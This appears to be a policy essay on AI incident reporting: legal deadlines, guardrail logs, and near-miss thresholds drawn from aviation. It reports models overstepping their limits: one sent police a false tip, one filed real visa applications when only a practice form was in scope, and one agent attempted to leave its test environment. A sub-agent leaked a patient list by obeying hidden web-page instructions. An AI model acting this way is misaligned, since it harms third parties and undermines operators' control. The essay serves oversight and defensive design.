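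Detecting an incident can take longer than reporting it. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that sent the Philadelphia police a false tip in July. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October, and the police criticised the delay of about two months. Most legal deadlines start when the company becomes aware of an event, so even a strict one would have shortened the delay by only the last few days. Detecting the tip sooner would have required a better search of the records.

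A report should give separate times for the event, its discovery and the notification. The guardrail record supplies only the time of the event. To establish the time of discovery, the company needs a log of when a staff member first opened the relevant flag or complaint, because a company that reports late has a motive to claim it discovered the event later than it did.

### What each scheme asks for, and how soon

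The table covers the main schemes. All the periods run from when the company learns of the event or determines that it qualifies.

| Scheme | Who reports | First report due | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD common reporting framework | Anyone | No deadline | Voluntary |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Applies on paper, but the high-risk requirements start later |
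| EU Code of Practice | Signatories with the most capable general-purpose models | 15 days; 10 for a death; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | In use |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since January |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | 72 hours | Due to start on 1 January 2027 |

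The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, published its framework for reporting AI incidents in 2025 so that reports from different places would be comparable. The framework has 29 criteria, seven of them compulsory for anyone who uses it. The OECD counts an event as an incident if an AI system directly or indirectly harms health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. It calls an event that could plausibly lead to such harm a "hazard".

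The AI Act defines a serious incident in similar terms and includes indirect harm. The European Commission's draft guidance of September 2025 gives the example of a system that misreads a medical image, leading a doctor to the wrong diagnosis. By the same reasoning, a wrongful block could count if it led hospital staff to treat a patient too late. If the pharmacist's assistant were a medical device, though, Article 73 would cover only breaches of fundamental rights, and the injury would be reported through Europe's existing system for devices.

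It is unclear how much Article 73 currently requires. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian et al., 2026) gives its starting date as 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed the requirements for high-risk systems. The paper also points out that harm triggers the duty to report, but a security breach alone does not. If an attacker took over an agent, the provider would have nothing to report under Article 73 until the takeover hurt someone. Companies that build a system on their own general-purpose model will report to the EU's AI Office, and others will report to national authorities.

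The Code of Practice is voluntary, but it sets out a way to meet a binding duty in Article 55 of the Act. A signatory must describe the chain of events, the harm, the model's outputs and the inputs behind them, and any failure or circumvention of its safeguards. It must also update the AI Office at least every four weeks and send a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. To describe how its safeguards were circumvented, it needs guardrail records of allowed requests as well as blocked ones.

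California requires far less. Its form covers the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain statement of what happened, and whether the developer was using the model internally. The law covers only a few kinds of event, which are stolen or altered model weights or loss of control of a model, if someone is injured or killed; harm from a catastrophic risk; and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A company could complete the form without consulting its logs, but it would need them to check whether its statement was true.

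Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and her office announced the 72-hour deadline shown in the table. Illinois has also enacted a law on frontier models that covers incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

These laws probably would not have required reports of some of the year's stranger incidents. Hoefer describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US visa form. When the practice version failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete applications there in May and August. Nobody was hurt and the department processed none of the applications, so no deadline in the table would have applied, but Anthropic told the government anyway.

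### Washington's voluntary rules

No general federal law requires AI companies to report incidents, although the White House now expects them to. On 29 September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. The accord has four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor, and a committee of the board. All four pass information up to the company's directors, and none sends it to a regulator.

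In October, the White House's new task force went further and said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. According to Hoefer, it then put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing the disclosure procedure.

The most useful federal document for designing records is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from NIST, NSA and CISA, which is voluntary. It defines a control incident as a significant action by an agent that neither its operator nor an attacker directed and that undermines the limits its operator has set. The visa applications look like a control incident. The patient list doesn't, because the sub-agent's instruction to send it came from hidden text on a web page, but it may well be a cybersecurity incident.

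The hospital could tell these categories apart only with the `prompted_by` field and the saved copy of the web page. Without them, an agent that obeyed an attacker looks the same as one that leaked the names unprompted. An attack calls for better protection against injected instructions, while an unprompted leak raises doubts about the model itself.

Hoefer's summary of the guidance includes tamper-resistant logs, reconstruction of what agents did, root cause analysis, and stronger controls before the system restarts. The details are still to come, since NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists evidence collection and information sharing among areas for future work.

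Binding federal reporting rules may take a while. A 2022 law, CIRCIA, will require operators of critical infrastructure to report major cyberattacks, but the rule to implement it was still awaiting White House review as of 10 November, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes a June bill on models' dangerous capabilities. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, including one that would require incident reporting, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

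In the meantime, companies set their own thresholds. Duball, in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, reports that OpenAI had notified 100 outside organisations about its models' activity by 30 September. It notified them when a model had bypassed an organisation's security controls, might have impaired an online service, or had otherwise harmed a website or service. This threshold is much lower than California's, and it is sensible because an organisation won't know to check its systems for damage until somebody tells it.

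### Which questions can a guardrail record answer?

Suppose that the pharmacist's blocked question did end badly. Without an answer, the hospital's staff underestimated the overdose and started the antidote too late, and the patient suffered serious liver damage. The company now has to write an incident report, and its guardrail record answers some of the questions at once:

| Question in the report | What the records supply | What people have to find out |
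|---|---|---|
| When did it happen? | The time of the block | When the harm began and when staff discovered it |
| Which system and rules were involved? | Model, classifier and policy versions | Who approved them |
| What did the guardrail do? | Score, threshold, action and message shown | Whether the block was right |
| What led up to it? | Earlier turns, or an agent's tool calls | What was happening on the ward |
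| Has it happened before? | Similar blocks and retries | Which of them did any harm |
| Who was harmed, and how badly? | Nothing | The patient's condition and prognosis |
| What caused the harm? | The order of events inside the service | How much the block contributed |
| What has the company changed? | Later versions and their dates | Why, and whether it worked |

The company's log ends when the crisis line number appears on the pharmacist's screen. The liver damage is recorded in the hospital's files, and the hospital may not know that the company has a record. If the block message includes a short reference number, the pharmacist can quote it in a complaint and both sides can find the same event. Similarly, Ezell and colleagues note that OpenAI users can include a conversation's ID when they report a problem.

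Cause is harder to establish than harm. The pharmacist may have looked up the dose elsewhere two minutes later, and a slow laboratory may have caused the delay. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that people and agents may give several versions of an event, with no single agreed truth. The report should attribute each version to its source, so that readers don't mistake the company's opinion about the cause for an entry from the log.

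Nobody can know for certain what the staff would have done if the guardrail had not blocked the question. The log can't show how many other clinicians got the same message and gave up without complaining, although a count of similar blocks would give an upper limit.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposed in 2025 that mandatory reports should include the type of event, the nature and severity of the harm, technical data, the people and organisations affected, and the context. Only the technical data would come mainly from logs. Regulators therefore can't get better reports by regulating logs alone, but good logs will free a company's staff to work on the other parts.

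### What to send and what to hold back

Besides the exact versions and redacted logs, Ezell and colleagues propose that the report include links to public documentation and a description of each tool the agent could use. They suggest linking to archived copies of public pages, since the current page may describe a newer product. The full logs would stay with the company unless investigators asked for them.

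Pustozerova and colleagues drew on 23 experts to list 17 elements that matter when someone attacks an agent. The list's best idea is to separate what the design allowed from what happened. The purchasing sub-agent may have had access to six tools and used two. The design may have required a person to approve every order, but the pharmacist had switched approvals off. A report that described only the design would make it look as if the hospital still had that safeguard in place.

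The list also includes reads and writes to the agent's memory. If an attacker plants an instruction there in January and the agent acts on it in September, the record of the September action doesn't show how the instruction got there. Pustozerova and colleagues note that the AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs could expire before anyone recognises such a slow compromise.

The listed elements include the authentication tokens the agent used, which help to show whose permissions it had. Copying a working token into a report would repeat LiteLLM's mistake and expose the token to more people, so the report should identify it by a keyed hash or an internal number.

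Pustozerova and colleagues also warn that an attacker might cause an incident because the company will have to report it, hoping the report reveals trade secrets or personal data. This is a strong reason to separate what a company logs from what it discloses. They leave the exact division as an open question, but suggest different levels of detail for the public, for people trying to reproduce the incident, and for courts.

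For standard reports they prefer fixed categories to narrative text, because a free description can identify someone. But categories can hide the cause of an incident. Ezell and colleagues cite two accidents involving the same model of self-driving car, one after the car braked unexpectedly and the other after it misidentified a stop sign. A simple form would list both as collisions with injuries, although an engineer would fix different parts of the car. The regulator should get the narrative in confidence, and the public version can use the categories.

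### Is a successful block a near miss?

The best argument for reporting near misses comes from aviation. On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain while approaching Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots but had no regular way to warn TWA's.

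The United States then set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which now receives around 100,000 reports a year. Pilots, controllers and others send the reports to NASA, which removes names before sharing them. The aviation regulator generally doesn't fine or suspend people for an unintentional violation if they reported it within ten days, though this protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

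In a comparable computer security case from 2020, a security company's software blocked an intrusion, and the company traced it to a server running a SolarWinds product. The company didn't investigate deeply enough to find that attackers had tampered with the product, which thousands of organisations used. A wider or deeper inquiry might have exposed the whole campaign sooner.

The objection to treating every block as a reportable near miss is the number of reports it would produce. The service in the drift example blocks 5,895 requests in a month, or about 71,000 a year. This one modest service would send a regulator about 70% as many reports as all of American aviation sends NASA, and some 60,000 of them would describe harmless requests. Reports from a few hundred such services would make an incident like SolarWinds hard to find among questions about medicine and plots of crime novels.

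The three US agencies define a control near miss as an event that didn't become a control incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. This excludes most blocked and flagged requests. A blocked request for malware doesn't count, because the user instructed the model. An agent's attempt to leave its test environment on its own initiative may count, depending on what would have stopped the agent if the guardrail hadn't.

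A useful test for whether to report a blocked event is therefore how much protection remained between it and the harm. European airlines must report when a plane's collision-avoidance system issues a command to climb or descend, even if the crew obeys and nobody is hurt. That system is the last automatic protection after air traffic control has failed. Airlines don't report every routine course change that a controller orders to keep two planes apart.

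By this test, blocks on an agent's tool calls will count more often than blocks on a user's question. If the guardrail had allowed the sub-agent's first call, the patient list would have reached the supplier within seconds. If it had allowed the request for a fake bank message, the fraudster would still have had to send the message and deceive somebody. A blocked request for help with a biological weapon might deserve a report even that early, because the possible harm is so large.

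Between reporting every block and reporting none, a regulator could ask for immediate notice of a few kinds of event:

- a last check stopped an agent from doing something its operator had forbidden
- someone got through after repeated blocks in a category such as weapons
- a guardrail failed and let requests through for more than an hour
- staff found a method that reliably defeats the guardrail and may work on other companies' models

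The regulator should set these thresholds itself, since a company that sets its own can raise them after a bad month. The last kind matters even if nobody has done any harm yet, because another company could use the warning, as TWA could have used United's.

For everything else, the company would need to report only quarterly totals of attempts, blocks, errors and confirmed misses for each category of harm. The totals can reveal a sudden rise in blocked requests about one type of weapon, but not whether it came from one persistent person or many curious ones, so the regulator would need the right to ask for the records behind an unusual figure. Similarly, under the EU Code, a signatory's report on a serious incident should already include patterns that the signatory can reasonably connect to the event, such as individual or aggregate data on near misses.

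Even totals can leak information if the regulator publishes them. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that someone could file carefully crafted reports and combine them with the published figures. Suppose the regulator announces 12 incidents in a narrow category, and a company with only one competitor knows that it filed 11 of them. It can then tell that its competitor filed the twelfth. The regulator can merge small categories or withhold low counts, but this would hide rare events, which may be the ones worth knowing about.

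Companies will also be slow to report near misses that could be used against them. Hoefer points out that a candid report of what failed and what engineers knew would help a plaintiff or prosecutor as much as someone trying to prevent the next incident. The Justice Department already instructs prosecutors to ask whether a company can reconstruct what its AI did. Pustozerova and colleagues cite the EU's aviation rules as evidence that reporting can be mandatory while the people who report are treated leniently. Those rules combine mandatory and voluntary reporting, require names to be removed, and protect people who make honest mistakes.

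The comparison with aviation is weaker when the reporter is a company. A pilot who admits a mistake has little to gain from repeating it, but an AI company may save money by leaving a weak guardrail in place and reporting its near misses every quarter. A fair arrangement would protect the employee who files the report, but would protect the company only the first time it reports a problem, and only if it then fixes the problem. The regulator would need the policy and classifier versions in each report to tell whether the problem had been reported before.
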